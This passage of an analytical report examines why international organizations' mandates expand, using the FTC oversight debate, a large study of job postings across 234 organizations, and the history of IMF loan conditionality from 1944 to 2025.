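In the numerical example, correcting the organization is as burdensome to its governments as 3 units of unwanted scope. The governments want a scope of 0, and the staff, who want 10, have already expanded it to 3. Suppose that an emergency makes the governments want 8, and scope rises to 8. When the emergency ends, the governments want 0 again. They would rather correct the organization than tolerate a scope of 8, so the staff do best to give up 5 units themselves and keep 3. Scope rose sharply and did not fall back to 0, but the crisis caused no lasting increase, because scope was already 3 before it began.

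The crisis has a lasting effect only if it changes something else. New beneficiaries and new treaty clauses might raise the cost of correction from 3 to 5, which would let the staff keep a scope of 5. Or the experience might persuade governments that they want a scope of 2 even in normal times. They would then tolerate 3 units more than that, so scope would again settle at 5.

In the first case, staff keep 2 extra units that governments no longer want, so the expansion is agent-driven. In the second, governments want the 2 extra units, so that part of the growth is principal-driven. A crisis is therefore better understood as an occasion for either kind of expansion than as a third explanation. The ratchet helps explain when mandates grow and why they don't shrink back, but not who wanted the growth.

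Changed beliefs complicate the test of whether governments would have ordered the work before the crisis. A crisis can make governments want a power they would not have granted before, as SARS apparently did with the WHO's emergency powers.

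## How researchers tell who started an expansion

Researchers have to infer from what governments and staff did whether governments would have ordered some work beforehand. The record often fits more than one explanation. Explanations that predict the same observations are called observationally equivalent, and researchers can't choose between them by collecting more of the same evidence.

The numerical example showed that the same scope can have different causes, and that making correction slightly easier would help tell them apart. A change in what the government wants can also help. Suppose three organizations each have a scope of 4. The loyal organization has a government that wants 4 and staff who obey. The cautious organization's staff want 10, but its government wants 1 and would correct anything above 4. The neglected organization's government also wants 1 but would tolerate anything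 up to 9, and the staff stop at 4 only because they want no more.

| Organization | Scope now | Scope if the government wants 1 unit less | Scope if correction becomes 1 unit easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cautious | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neglected | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A government that doesn't object to what an organization does may be satisfied with a loyal organization, may be deterring a cautious one, or may be neglecting it. Researchers can't tell which by looking only at the present. If the government's wishes changed, only the neglected organization would fail to adjust. To tell loyalty from caution, researchers would have to observe whether the organization behaves differently when it becomes harder or easier to correct, which they seldom can.

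### Did Congress control the Federal Trade Commission?

The best-known argument about this problem concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law. In the 1970s the FTC sued the largest oil and cereal companies, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Congress attacked the agency in hearings in 1979. Over the next two years, Congress stopped the advertising rule and the most controversial investigations, and gave itself a veto over the agency's rules. The common view was that the FTC had gotten out of control because Congress hadn't been watching it.

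In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran disputed the usual argument that agencies were independent, which was that Congress rarely held oversight hearings and paid little attention to appointments and budgets. Members of Congress can also reward an agency through its budget, influence who gets nominated, and save hearings for agencies that misbehave. If those methods work, hearings will seldom be needed, so one would expect them to be rare whether Congress was neglecting an agency or controlling it.

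Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested the two views against each other by examining whether the FTC's choice of cases changed with the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those preferences with a liberal lobbying group's ratings of senators, which correctly predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer law on lending and a smaller share under older laws, such as those on labeling fur and wool.

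After the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank from 14 members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the whole Senate's fell from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran concluded that in the 1979 hearings, new overseers were reversing their predecessors' policy. As late as 1977, Congress had been criticizing the FTC for writing rules too slowly. Michael Pertschuk, the chairman it attacked in 1979, had worked for the Senate committee and written much of the legislation he was enforcing.

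However, the case statistics end in 1976, so they don't cover the sudden change that would have best tested the theory. For about two years after that change, the FTC continued work that its new overseers disliked. Weingast and Moran attribute this to the number of cases already under way and perhaps to Pertschuk's stubbornness, but an independent agency would also have continued until someone punished it.

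Terry Moe, who had helped revise Niskanen's budget model, replied in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the article, he objected that the theory showed how Congress might control an agency but not that it would. Legislators have little reason to correct an agency unless voters care, so it can move far from what they want before they act. Correcting it is also hard, because new laws are difficult to pass, the president makes the appointments, and a budget cut is a strange punishment for an agency that enforces a law too little.

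Moe's other main objection was that the FTC had several principals. For years politicians had used it to give their supporters jobs. After a critical report by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed many of these people and made the agency active. Many in Congress resisted losing the jobs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* (2024) also reports that Nixon's appointees demanded change, helped by the press and a damning 1969 report by the American Bar Association.

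If Moe is right, the correlation between senators' ratings and FTC cases may be misleading, because public enthusiasm for consumer protection could have influenced the Senate, the White House and the agency at the same time. But his history doesn't support the idea of a runaway agency, because he credits the president instead of the subcommittee, and both were elected overseers. The FTC's permanent staff aren't the main cause in either account.

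The debate also matters for designing restraints. Weingast and Moran argued that the veto over agency rules, which Congress had already written into 193 laws, mostly gave committees more power. If a committee wants an agency to grow, giving it more control won't keep the agency small. According to Pollack's *Learning from the Americanists (again)*, later work on Congress concentrated on when legislators choose to grant discretion.

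### What four tests can show

Researchers can look for situations in which the explanations predict different things. Four are useful, though none is enough alone.

| Situation | Governments assign the work | Staff pursue their own aims | Staff anticipate the leading government |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work begins | Governments move first | Staff move first | Staff move first |
| Staff and the leading government disagree | The government gets its way | Staff get their way | Staff usually give way without a fight |
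| The leading government's priorities change | Scope changes after new instructions | Scope stays the same | Scope changes before any instructions |
| Support for the work ends | Scope shrinks when governments end the task | Scope lasts as long as staff can pay for it | Scope shrinks without an order |

Researchers need good records to find out who acted first. At UNDP, administrators proposed adaptation work before the board endorsed it, but nobody could check what governments had said in private. Knowing who acted first also tells researchers only who made the proposal, because staff who correctly guess what a government wants will propose it before the government does.

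Researchers can learn more about who started an expansion when an institution and its member governments disagree, because they can infer little from the outcome when everyone wants the same thing. Two interviewees told Liu that the United States had consistently warned the International Labour Organization (ILO) against climate work unrelated to labor. One also described a senior ILO leader who thought that climate, "not these labor issues", was the organization's future. The ILO's actions in such disagreements are better evidence than any amount of work that both sides like. But cautious staff avoid these conflicts, so the ones researchers can see are probably unusual.

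A sudden change in a government's priorities is most useful to researchers when it has nothing to do with the organization. A national election is a good example, since hardly anyone votes based on what a development bank does. If the bank's work changes direction after an election, its staff are evidently paying attention to the government. But the new government may also be giving orders, and researchers can't easily separate the two unless they know exactly when each thing happened.

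If an institution quickly reduces its scope after support ends, that is strong evidence that the support mattered. Continued work is harder to interpret, because staff may be attached to it or have contracts to complete, or beneficiaries may have persuaded some governments to defend it, as in the ratchet effect.

### Why staff would follow a government that hasn't asked

Anticipatory expansion requires staff to care what a powerful government wants even when it gives no instructions. Liu starts from the fact that governments can take a problem to another organization, to an informal group or directly to another government. An organization that the leading government stops using may lose money and posts, and its remaining work may be dull. Officials therefore have a reason to keep that government interested, whether they want a secure career or worthwhile work.

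Institutions can start an expansion by hiring specialists before anyone asks for the work. According to Liu, the initiative often comes from senior managers in strategy, fundraising or external relations. A senior economist said that junior staff at the World Bank have some freedom to explore ideas, but that managers judge those ideas by the priorities of important governments before lobbying for them. Junior staff feel less of this pressure and may sincerely believe they chose their subject for its own sake.

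In *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, a draft marked "very preliminary", Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2021) show that even this much calculation may be unnecessary. In their model, a secretariat wants as many projects approved as possible, whatever they are. One powerful government cares only about a project's political value. The other members care only about its development value, which the secretariat can estimate but not measure exactly. The powerful government announces how it will vote, the secretariat decides whether to propose the project, and then the members vote.

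The secretariat gains ψ if the members approve a project. Preparing a proposal costs it c, and a defeat costs it a further ρ in reputation. If p is the chance of approval, a proposal is worthwhile when

pψ − (1 − p)ρ − c ≥ 0, or p ≥ (c + ρ)/(ψ + ρ)

With ψ = 10, c = 1 and ρ = 5, the secretariat needs at least a 40 percent chance of winning.

Suppose the powerful government has 20 percent of the votes, the other members share the rest equally, and a project needs half the votes to pass. If the powerful government supports the project, it needs another 30 percent of the votes, which means 37.5 percent of the other members. If the government opposes it, the project needs 62.5 percent of them. A mediocre project may get the support of 37.5 percent but not 62.5 percent. The secretariat will therefore propose mediocre projects if the powerful government likes them, but will propose projects the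 government dislikes only if they are good.

Malis and colleagues call this "shading". A secretariat that does this has received no orders from the powerful government, and has no loyalty to it or particular fear of it. An outsider might still conclude that the secretariat was taking orders, because it would favor that government and rarely lose a vote. Its motive is the one in Niskanen's original theory, but a voting rule makes its behavior look like obedience. This model would predict the high acceptance rate for the UN Secretariat's peacekeeping proposals, but so would other explanations.

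The model also suggests a new test, because it implies that shading should be weakest where staff can measure results best. If the secretariat could measure a project's development value perfectly and shared what it knew, the other members would all approve any project worth more than their share of the cost. They could outvote the powerful government, so its opinion would no longer affect what the secretariat proposed. The powerful government would gain less from such an organization and might leave it, so governments may not welcome too much expertise.

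Malis and colleagues don't test this prediction, and the secretariat in their model chooses between projects rather than fields of work. One can treat a new field as a large project, but the model then assumes that members get to vote on it, and managers who expand by hiring may never put the expansion to a vote.

### What 630,500 job advertisements show

The largest test of anticipatory expansion is a February 2026 working paper by Liu, who collected 630,500 job postings from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024. Liu classified 3,106 postings by hand to train and check a language model, which sorted the rest among 27 subjects. A posting that covers three subjects counts as one-third of a job in each. Liu then averages these fractions across an organization's postings in each quarter to get each subject's share of its work.

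Managers write job postings to attract suitable applicants, so they have less reason to exaggerate work that governments like than they would in speeches or annual reports. Human resources officers said a misleading posting would attract the wrong people, and staff said their daily work closely matched the postings.

The study then uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that work on AI rises from 5 to 30 percent at the organizations of interest, and from 5 to 7 percent at organizations with little reason to take it up. The method treats the 2-point rise as a general trend and attributes the other 23 points to whatever happened to the organizations of interest. This is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

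Liu applied this method to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and to the Paris climate negotiations of 2015, leaving out organizations that already specialized in the subject. Liu treats the member with the largest economy as the leading state, and counts it as having raised the subject's priority if it mentioned the subject more often in its UN General Assembly speeches. A third comparison covers the year after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, when US-led organizations could expect less American support for climate work.

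| Event | Organizations | Estimated change in focus |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Leading state raised the priority of AI | Up 23.7 points on telecommunications and AI |
| ChatGPT's release | Others | No significant change |
| Paris negotiations | Leading state raised the priority of climate | Up 27.5 points on climate |
| Paris negotiations | Others | No significant change |
| 2016 US election | US-led development bodies | Down 26.1 points on climate |
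| 2016 US election | All US-led bodies | Down 8.6 points on climate, not significant |

Staff convictions alone do not easily explain this pattern. ChatGPT appeared everywhere at once, but organizations reacted differently depending on their leading state. The reaction to AI was also stronger where the leading state's economy was much larger than those of the next few members. Most of the climate jobs were for mid-level or senior people on longer contracts, which suggests that the hiring was more than symbolic. If staff held on to every task they acquired, one would not expect the fall after 2016.

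### How far to trust the numbers

Defining the leading state as the member with the largest economy produces some odd results. Liu describes Japan as the government that matters at the Asian Development Bank. But the United States is also a member and has a larger economy, so the bank is counted among the 11 US-led development bodies that would be expected to retreat from climate work after 2016. Random errors like this usually make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one, but they also make it less certain that staff were watching the government Liu identifies as the leader.

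The AI result also depends on Liu's judgment about how to code three countries. The United States, China and Indonesia all mentioned AI in their speeches, but Liu recoded them as not prioritizing international cooperation on it, because the United States preferred decentralized regulation and private standards, China accepted governance only through the UN, and Indonesia was mainly interested in redistribution to developing countries. These readings are defensible, but the United States is the leading state in dozens of organizations, including most of the UN system, so recoding it determines much of the comparison.

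After the recoding, nearly all the organizations whose leading state prioritized AI are European. Many are agencies of the European Union, which was negotiating its AI Act in the same months. These agencies may have hired people because the law was coming, which would make the growth principal-driven. Liu found the same result after excluding the European Commission, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the other agencies could also anticipate the law.

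The outcome covers more than AI, because so few postings concerned AI that the study combined them with telecommunications, a category that includes the internet. AI alone made up well under 1 percent of all job focus even at its peak, so most of the 23.7 points must come from other digital work. Data collection ended in March 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release. A simpler method without control organizations gave increases of 11 to 28 points, depending on which quarters it included, and the smallest increase was not statistically significant.

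The Paris comparison had only four control organizations, including one that looks for missing persons and one that studies cancer. The estimate for organizations whose leading state did not raise the priority of climate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. That group also includes the European Commission and the European Investment Bank. The measure records changes in attention, so a government that already talked a lot about climate could be grouped with one that ignored it.

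The size of the effects is another reason for caution. Across all organizations, environmental work never took up much more than a fifth of job focus, so a fall of 26 points is surprisingly large. Part of the fall may reflect more climate hiring at the control organizations. Small numbers of postings can also produce big swings, and the IMF, one of the 11 development bodies, has only 1,256 in the data, or fewer than 20 a quarter.

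A larger share of the postings doesn't necessarily mean more work, either. If an organization advertises ten jobs one quarter and only four the next because of a hiring freeze, with one job on climate each time, its climate focus rises from 10 to 25 percent. Liu acknowledges that the study measures shifts in emphasis. Staff numbers in the UN system grew by only about 3 percent a year, so new subjects must have partly displaced old ones. The study is therefore better evidence of which way mandates move than of whether organizations grow.

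### Did money or instructions come first?

Even if all the estimates are right, they show only that organizations respond to their leading state, which could happen whether staff are loyal or cautious. The decline after the 2016 election doesn't distinguish between the two, because the year it covers includes more than nine months of Trump's presidency, when his officials could give instructions openly and staff may have been obeying them.

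To look for signs that governments were directing the expansion, Liu combined the postings with 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, covering 90 organizations. If donors were pushing organizations into climate work, climate hiring should rise after earmarked climate money does. The study found no such pattern one, two or three years later. In one version of the analysis, a larger share of climate money was followed by less climate focus the next year.

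This counts against the idea that donors simply buy expansion, but it doesn't rule out other forms of donor influence. An organization might hire people in the same year that a grant arrives, or as soon as a donor informally promises one. A government can also use its vote on the core budget, or its influence over who becomes the organization's head, without earmarking any money. The test also covers only climate. At UNDP, the environmental unit depended on separate trust-fund money from the start.

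Interviewees mostly credited senior managers with the initiative, and their accounts are the only direct evidence on unrecorded requests. But nine of the 14 interviews involved the IMF or the ILO. Half of the interviewees had held senior or leadership positions, and such people may prefer to remember themselves as having taken the initiative. Interviewees also said that governments approve budgets and the number of new posts but rarely take an interest in individual job descriptions. This supports the claim that managers decide whom to hire, but it doesn't show whether someone from an important finance ministry had already suggested what the new staff should work on.

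## Why IMF loan conditions spread into structural reform

The IMF's loan agreements show a mandate growing over a much longer period than job advertisements do. A government that borrows from the Fund usually signs a letter of intent listing the policies it will adopt. At first these requirements, known as conditionality, limited budget deficits and credit growth. By the late 1990s they also covered privatization, bankruptcy law and bank supervision.

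In *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective*, Babb and Buira (2004) divide this history into three phases, each of which added conditions without removing the old ones. They argue that "mission push" describes the last phase better than "mission creep" because the US Treasury pushed the Fund into it.

### From no conditions to fiscal targets

The Fund's founding treaty, the 1944 Articles of Agreement, did not provide for conditions on loans. Members agreed to keep their exchange rates fixed, and the Fund would lend foreign currency to those that ran short so that they wouldn't have to shrink their economies to pay for imports.

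The United States soon blocked loans until the Fund agreed to demand real policy commitments from borrowers, and it kept the Fund from lending to countries that received Marshall Plan aid. In 1950 members drew nothing from the Fund. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, adds that the other members objected to conditions.

The staff worked out the conditions using a method called financial programming, which starts from the idea that a country's money is backed by foreign reserves or by credit created at home. Suppose people will want to hold 100 units of money and the Fund wants the central bank to have 30 units of reserves. Domestic credit then can't exceed 70, and the government has to keep its borrowing within that limit. If credit goes above 70, people will spend part of the excess on imports, and reserves will fall.

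Babb and Buira suggest that the Fund, then young and with few customers, was also looking for a "market niche". Fiscal and monetary targets were easy to measure, applied to every borrower in the same way and pleased the United States, the most powerful member. The Fund began to specialize in Latin America, where inflation and payments deficits were common. This phase was mainly principal-driven because the United States demanded the conditions, although the staff chose their content. The practice was well over a decade old when a 1969 amendment to the Articles gave it a legal basis.

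Three agreements with Peru show how the conditions accumulated. A performance criterion is a condition that a borrower must meet to receive the next part of the loan, unless the Executive Board waives it.

| Year | Length | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 2 pages | No explicit performance criteria |
| 1963 | 6 pages | Fiscal and monetary targets, and a ban on exchange restrictions and multiple exchange rates |
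| 1993 | 13 pages | The same types, plus limits on foreign debt, a target for reserves, freer trade, privatization and looser labor law |

### The Fund and the private banks

When the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s, the IMF lost one of its main jobs. Many developing countries could also borrow from private banks without conditions, so the number of IMF programs fell sharply. The Fund responded by softening some of its terms. Officials who want more lending may therefore have to give up some control over borrowers. This trade-off is hard to reconcile with any theory in which an organization simply wants more of both.

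After the Latin American debt crisis began in 1982, more letters of intent required governments to keep up payments to private creditors and to limit new foreign debt, and by the end of the decade these conditions were routine. In letters from six Latin American and Caribbean countries, the share with a performance criterion against falling behind on foreign payments rose from less than 20 percent in 1972–81 to nearly 80 percent in 1982–96.

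The political scientist Erica Gould argues in *Money Talks* (2006) that private financiers influenced IMF loan conditions. A loan from the Fund often covers only part of what a country needs, so a program may fail unless banks lend too, and the banks can ask for terms that protect them. *IMF conditionality and the economic exposure of its shareholders* (Breen 2012) cites one of Gould's examples. Under Ghana's 1983 program, the Fund's money went to the Bank of England and from there directly to Standard Chartered, to repay a short-term loan.

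Gould's explanation fits the debt-crisis phase well, because the new conditions directly served the banks. But the Fund also required the banks to grant new loans and restructure old ones. Babb and Buira describe an alliance that gave the banks some insurance against default and the Fund extra money and more authority over borrowers. Banks are not the Fund's principals, so this growth was agent-driven if they dealt directly with the staff, and at least partly principal-driven if they worked through their own governments. Both probably happened. Gould's explanation is weaker for later conditions, such as those on labor law, because foreign banks gained from them only indirectly.

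### How structural conditions multiplied

Structural conditions change a country's laws and institutions. A government can abandon a deficit target when its loan ends, but it can't easily take back a company it has sold. According to Stone, the share of IMF lending that carried substantial conditions of any kind rose from 26 percent in the 1970s to 66 percent by the end of the 1980s.

Babb and Buira, using the Fund's figures, report that the average program had 2 structural performance criteria in 1987, 6 in 1990, 12 in 1995 and 16 in 1997, before the number fell to 12 in 1999. During the Asian financial crisis, structural conditions peaked at 94 for Korea, 73 for Thailand and 140 for Indonesia.

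The averages probably include more than performance criteria. Chwieroth (2014), in *Professional ties that bind*, examined 81 loans made between 1983 and 1998 and found at most 14 performance criteria of all kinds in any loan. Indonesia's 1997 loan had ten when the Board approved it. Many of the other structural conditions were prior actions, which a government must take before it gets a loan, or benchmarks, which are steps toward a reform. Missing a benchmark does not automatically stop loan payments. The average number of prior actions rose from less than 0.5 per program in 1987–90 to more than five in 1997–2000.

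This change gave the staff more power. They could check a deficit every three months, but they had no similar way to measure a government's progress toward privatizing its telephone company, so they had to judge whether it had done enough. Most borrowers also missed at least some performance criteria, and the Board usually followed the staff's advice on whether to grant a waiver. An organization that wanted more authority would have welcomed this discretion, but the staff would have gained it even if governments had ordered every new condition.

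The staff were also divided. Joseph Gold, who had long directed the legal department, denied that the Fund's purposes gave it jurisdiction over economic growth. Jacques Polak, who had devised the monetary approach behind the early targets, opposed adding the free movement of capital to the Articles.

### Did the US Treasury push the Fund?

Babb and Buira consider three possible reasons why IMF loan conditions spread into structural reform. The Fund's resources were shrinking compared with world trade, economists were becoming more confident in free markets, and the Reagan and Thatcher governments wanted developing countries to open their economies. They conclude that American pressure mattered most. In 1985 US Treasury Secretary James Baker called on the Fund and the World Bank to promote freer markets and strengthen the private sector, and the Fund supported his plan.

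Structural conditions were rare before the mid-1980s, so the timing is consistent with US Treasury influence. The Treasury also had the means to exert it. Since 1948 the staff, rather than Board members, have negotiated with borrowers. The Board sees a program at the end and almost never rejects it, but the staff have traditionally consulted the American director beforehand.

However, a footnote in the same paper complicates the argument. During the 1980s the staff brought many proposals for structural conditions to the Board. Resistance was "initially fierce", particularly from directors representing developing countries, but weakened over time. If the Treasury was pushing for these conditions, many of the staff already wanted them but had to overcome resistance from the rest of the membership. It is unclear from the footnote whether the proposals began before Baker's speech or whether the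 staff were responding to Washington.

By the early 2000s, many academic economists had become critical of rapid liberalization, and the Fund's own head of research had conceded that freeing capital movements did not raise growth. The Fund kept promoting liberalization anyway, which Babb and Buira take as another sign of outside pressure. Habit could explain the delay just as well, since economists who trained in the 1970s and 1980s were by then running departments, and an organization can take years to change its standard advice.

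The most persuasive evidence that governments assigned the Fund new tasks concerns money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The Fund's economists had little expertise in these subjects, which became American priorities after September 11, 2001, and the staff had little apparent reason to choose this work themselves. But loan conditions on these subjects came after structural conditions had already peaked, so they can't explain the privatization and trade reforms of the previous 15 years.

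Ariel Buira worked for the secretariat of the Group of 24, which coordinates developing countries' positions at the IMF and the World Bank, so he was not a neutral observer. He and Babb presented the paper at one of the group's meetings. The group's members were subject to the conditions, and the paper recommends giving them more say on the Board. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but ranking American pressure first is a judgment based on circumstantial evidence, as the paper acknowledges.

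The Board's early resistance suggests that most governments would not have ordered the structural work beforehand. The structural phase therefore looks like a joint product of the staff, who supplied the proposals, and the United States, whose support helped get them past a reluctant Board. Governments much more clearly drove the later conditions on terrorism.

### What the statistical studies found

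Stone tested American influence on programs in 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. The study sorted conditions into 19 categories, such as domestic credit, banking and privatization, and counted how many applied to a country at each review. The average was about six.

Countries that received American aid were 39 percent more likely to have a program approved. They also got narrower conditions, but only if they were financially vulnerable, for instance because they had a lot of short-term debt. For a highly vulnerable country with a capable administration, a large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) went with one-third fewer categories of conditions. Stone concludes that the United States normally leaves the Fund alone and steps in when an important friend is in trouble and asks for help.

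This account and Babb and Buira's can both be true. Suppose the United States persuades the Fund to raise the usual number of categories of conditions from 4 to 10, then gets an ally's program reduced from 10 to 7. Comparing borrowers in the same year would show that American friendship lowers the number by 3, but it would miss the earlier increase, which still left the ally with more than the original 4. Stone's data begin in 1992, when structural conditions were already common, so they can't show who started the trend.

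The same study is stronger evidence against the idea that the staff simply wanted as much power as possible. Such a staff would impose the most conditions on countries with the fewest alternatives. Stone found that vulnerable countries did not get broader conditions, and that governments eager to borrow got narrower ones. Poor countries did get broader conditions, which Stone attributes to the staff's belief that these countries needed more reform. The results also offer little support for the theory that governments seek conditions to overcome opponents at home, since each additional party in a governing coalition was associated with about 2 percent fewer categories of conditions.

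Breen studied the economic interests of the Fund's five largest shareholders at the time: the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. If a borrower breaks a binding condition, the Fund may suspend the loan, and the country may then default on its debts to foreign banks. Governments whose banks have lent heavily to a country should therefore want it to face fewer binding conditions. Breen coded 641 letters of intent from 87 countries between 1997 and 2006. The letters averaged 9.4 binding conditions each.

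The results agreed with this prediction. A one-standard-deviation increase in the exposure of shareholders' banks was associated with 14.6 percent fewer binding conditions. The same increase was associated with 12 percent fewer for their exporters' exposure and 6.5 percent fewer for American military aid. However, nearly half of the data on bank exposure were missing, so the main results for banks come from fewer than 200 letters. Breen found no effect from the staff's autonomy, but this was a weak test because the measure of autonomy changed only with the Fund's budget and staff numbers in those years.

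Chwieroth asked whether the staff's beliefs influenced loan conditions. Beliefs are hard to observe, so he used education as a substitute. He recorded which of 208 IMF staff members and 410 senior officials in developing countries had a graduate degree in economics from an American or British university. According to surveys of economists, such training tends to instill confidence in markets.

Loans designed by departments with more Anglo-American economists contained more binding conditions when few of the borrower's officials had this training. Argentina's 1984 loan, for example, had ten binding conditions, well above the average of about six, and none of the three officials Chwieroth counted had such a degree. The staff apparently doubted that the government would carry out the reforms unless it had to. Officials with the same training as the staff did not get easier terms, perhaps because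 the staff still worried about what a later government might do.

Unlike Stone and Breen, Chwieroth found no decisive American influence. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because their samples and measures differ. Chwieroth measured political closeness to the United States by votes at the UN. Those votes had no clear effect in Stone's study either, but aid did. The two studies of binding conditions, by Breen and Chwieroth, also don't support Vaubel's suggestion that officials ease terms to lend more before a quota review. Breen found no difference at such times, and Chwieroth found stricter terms.

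All three studies explain differences in the number of conditions between borrowers better than they explain why conditions spread. In Chwieroth's sample, the average number of binding conditions hardly changed over 16 years, because most of the growth was in prior actions and benchmarks, which the study did not count. In the 1990s, the share of Anglo-American economists rose in every regional department of the Fund while structural conditions increased. This is consistent with an explanation based on beliefs, but many other things also rose in that decade.

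### Shrinking resources and failed programs

Scarce resources could explain why the Fund demanded more from borrowers, but not why it turned to privatization and bankruptcy law. Its resources fell from 14 percent of world imports in 1970 to 6 percent in 1990 and under 3 percent by 2004. A lender with less money has to ration it, and can do so by setting stricter conditions, but stricter deficit targets would have rationed loans just as well.

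The timing doesn't fit the scarcity explanation well either. Structural conditions declined after the late 1990s, even though the Fund's resources were still shrinking relative to trade. In 2009, governments of the G20, a group of major economies, committed $750 billion to strengthen the Fund. Conditions were somewhat lighter for a few years but had become heavier again by 2014. Scarcity may have made conditions seem more necessary, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

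Another explanation, from Barnett and Finnemore, is that organizations respond to failure by defining the problem more broadly. Suppose a government cuts spending as agreed, but its deficit returns because state-owned companies keep losing money. The staff may conclude that the next program has to reform the companies. If the government sells them to buyers who borrowed from badly run banks, the program after that may have to cover bank supervision. Police training led to further tasks in the same way.

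The Asian crisis fits this pattern because it persuaded many people at the Fund that markets can't work properly without sound bankruptcy laws and independent bank regulators. Research that Chwieroth cites finds that programs with more binding conditions fail more often. If the added conditions cause these failures, and the Fund responds to failure by adding more, the number of conditions could keep growing. But the Fund may simply impose more conditions on countries where success was always unlikely.

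Failure can also lead an organization to do less. In 2002 the Fund adopted guidelines that called for fewer conditions, partly because of high failure rates. Failure therefore explains why the Fund changed its programs better than it explains how it changed them, which depended on what the staff and powerful governments thought had gone wrong.

### What happened after the peak

The 2002 guidelines did not have an immediate effect everywhere. Turkey's 2003 agreement still came with 38 prior actions and 42 structural benchmarks. The best source on the longer trend is *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, for which Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King extracted 55,465 conditions from loans to 131 countries.

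| Period | Structural conditions per country, yearly average |
|---|---|
| 1998–99 | About 16 |
| 2001–07 | About 12 |
| 2008 | Sharp drop |
| 2014 | 12.1 |

The median number of conditions of all types was about 42 a year between 1996 and 2007. It fell to between 33 and 35 after the global financial crisis began, partly because the Fund phased out structural performance criteria around 2008. Benchmarks then replaced those criteria. In 2014, Christine Lagarde, then the Fund's managing director, said of structural adjustment, "We don't do that any more." That year the median rose to 44, and programs contained more benchmarks than in any other year studied.

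Kentikelenis and colleagues accuse the Fund of hypocrisy. The numbers support the claim that structural conditions returned, but only 35 programs were active in 2014, so a few demanding ones could have raised the average. Counting conditions also gives the sale of a national airline the same weight as a minor change to tax forms.

Some of the IMF's apparent restraint may be because borrowers had little left to reform. In the mid- and late 1990s, 70 to 80 percent of programs included conditions on state-owned companies, compared with 50 to 60 percent more recently. Countries that had borrowed for many years accounted for much of the decline. Their median fell from two such conditions per year before 2009 to none afterward, while new borrowers had one.

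Conditions requiring countries to free capital movements did disappear. Kentikelenis and colleagues found none in programs from the decade before their study. By then the Fund's economists had come to accept that capital controls could be useful. This weakens Babb and Buira's argument that the Fund promoted liberalization mainly because of outside pressure, since a change in professional opinion seems to have been enough to end the practice, even if it took years.

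Criticism reversed only part of the growth in loan conditions. Neither the IMF staff nor the leading governments seem to have wanted to return to the programs of the early 1980s.

### How climate and gender work began

The Fund's more recent expansion has been largely in surveillance, its regular review of each member's economy. Surveillance produces advice, which governments can ignore, so adding a subject there is less intrusive than adding a loan condition. The Articles' provisions on surveillance have not changed since 1978. The 2024 evaluation by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office examined five subjects for which the Board approved strategies between 2018 and 2022: governance, social spending, digital money, climate change and gender.

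In all five cases, the managing director started the process by putting the subject into the Fund's policy agenda and work program. The evaluators found that publishing this agenda so often gave management an incentive to keep adding subjects, to avoid repeating itself. The Fund's work may therefore have grown partly for a reason other than ambition or ideology.

Most Executive Directors thought that the choices about how far to go had been driven largely by the managing director, who had room to decide because the Board couldn't agree, and by the preferences of a few members with many votes. The Board held 28 meetings on the five strategies, but the staff also consulted some directors privately and changed proposals in ways that the others didn't know about. Many directors said it was hard to change course once the managing director had begun.

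The Board was less generous with money. In 2021 it approved a smaller budget increase than management had requested, and treated it as a one-time measure. It endorsed and published some strategies but declined to fund them fully, so the staff had to scale them down. The Fund's time-recording system couldn't show how many hours staff spent on each subject, so directors didn't know what the new work cost.

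By 2024 the IMF had not declared any of the newer subjects irrelevant to its work, although Shambaugh had complained about climate a year earlier. In a published statement, the managing director fully endorsed two of the evaluation's recommendations, including one for clearer guidance on the newer subjects.

This phase fits anticipatory expansion better than the earlier phases do. Management acted first and paid close attention to the members with the most votes. The climate and gender strategies date from 2021 and 2022, when the Biden administration favored work on both. But the evaluation doesn't name the influential members or report what they asked for in private, so some of what looks like anticipation may have been a response to requests.

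### The American campaign to narrow the Fund's work

The second Trump administration reversed the American position. In February 2025 it ordered a review of US membership in all international organizations. In the April 23 speech in which he complained about climate and gender work, Bessent told the Fund and the World Bank to "step back from their sprawling and unfocused agendas", according to Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025). He said the administration wanted to cooperate with both institutions if they kept to their missions, according to Reuters' *US Treasury's Bessent urges IMF, World Bank refocus core missions* (2025).

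The Fund's leaders seem to have already begun to adjust. Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) accused them of censoring themselves on climate and gender at that month's meetings. The Bretton Woods Project campaigns for more work on these subjects, so it had a reason to notice the silence and perhaps exaggerate it. The February order had also already made Washington's wishes fairly clear to the leaders. Even if they avoided these subjects in speeches, the staff's work may not have changed.

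That October, the committee of finance ministers that guides the Fund failed to agree on a joint communiqué for the eighth meeting in a row. Its Saudi chair instead issued a statement that followed the American position on efficiency, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's Statement Analysis Annual Meetings 2025* (2025). Disagreement among members had earlier allowed the managing director to add subjects, but it apparently did not protect the Fund from the United States, its largest shareholder.

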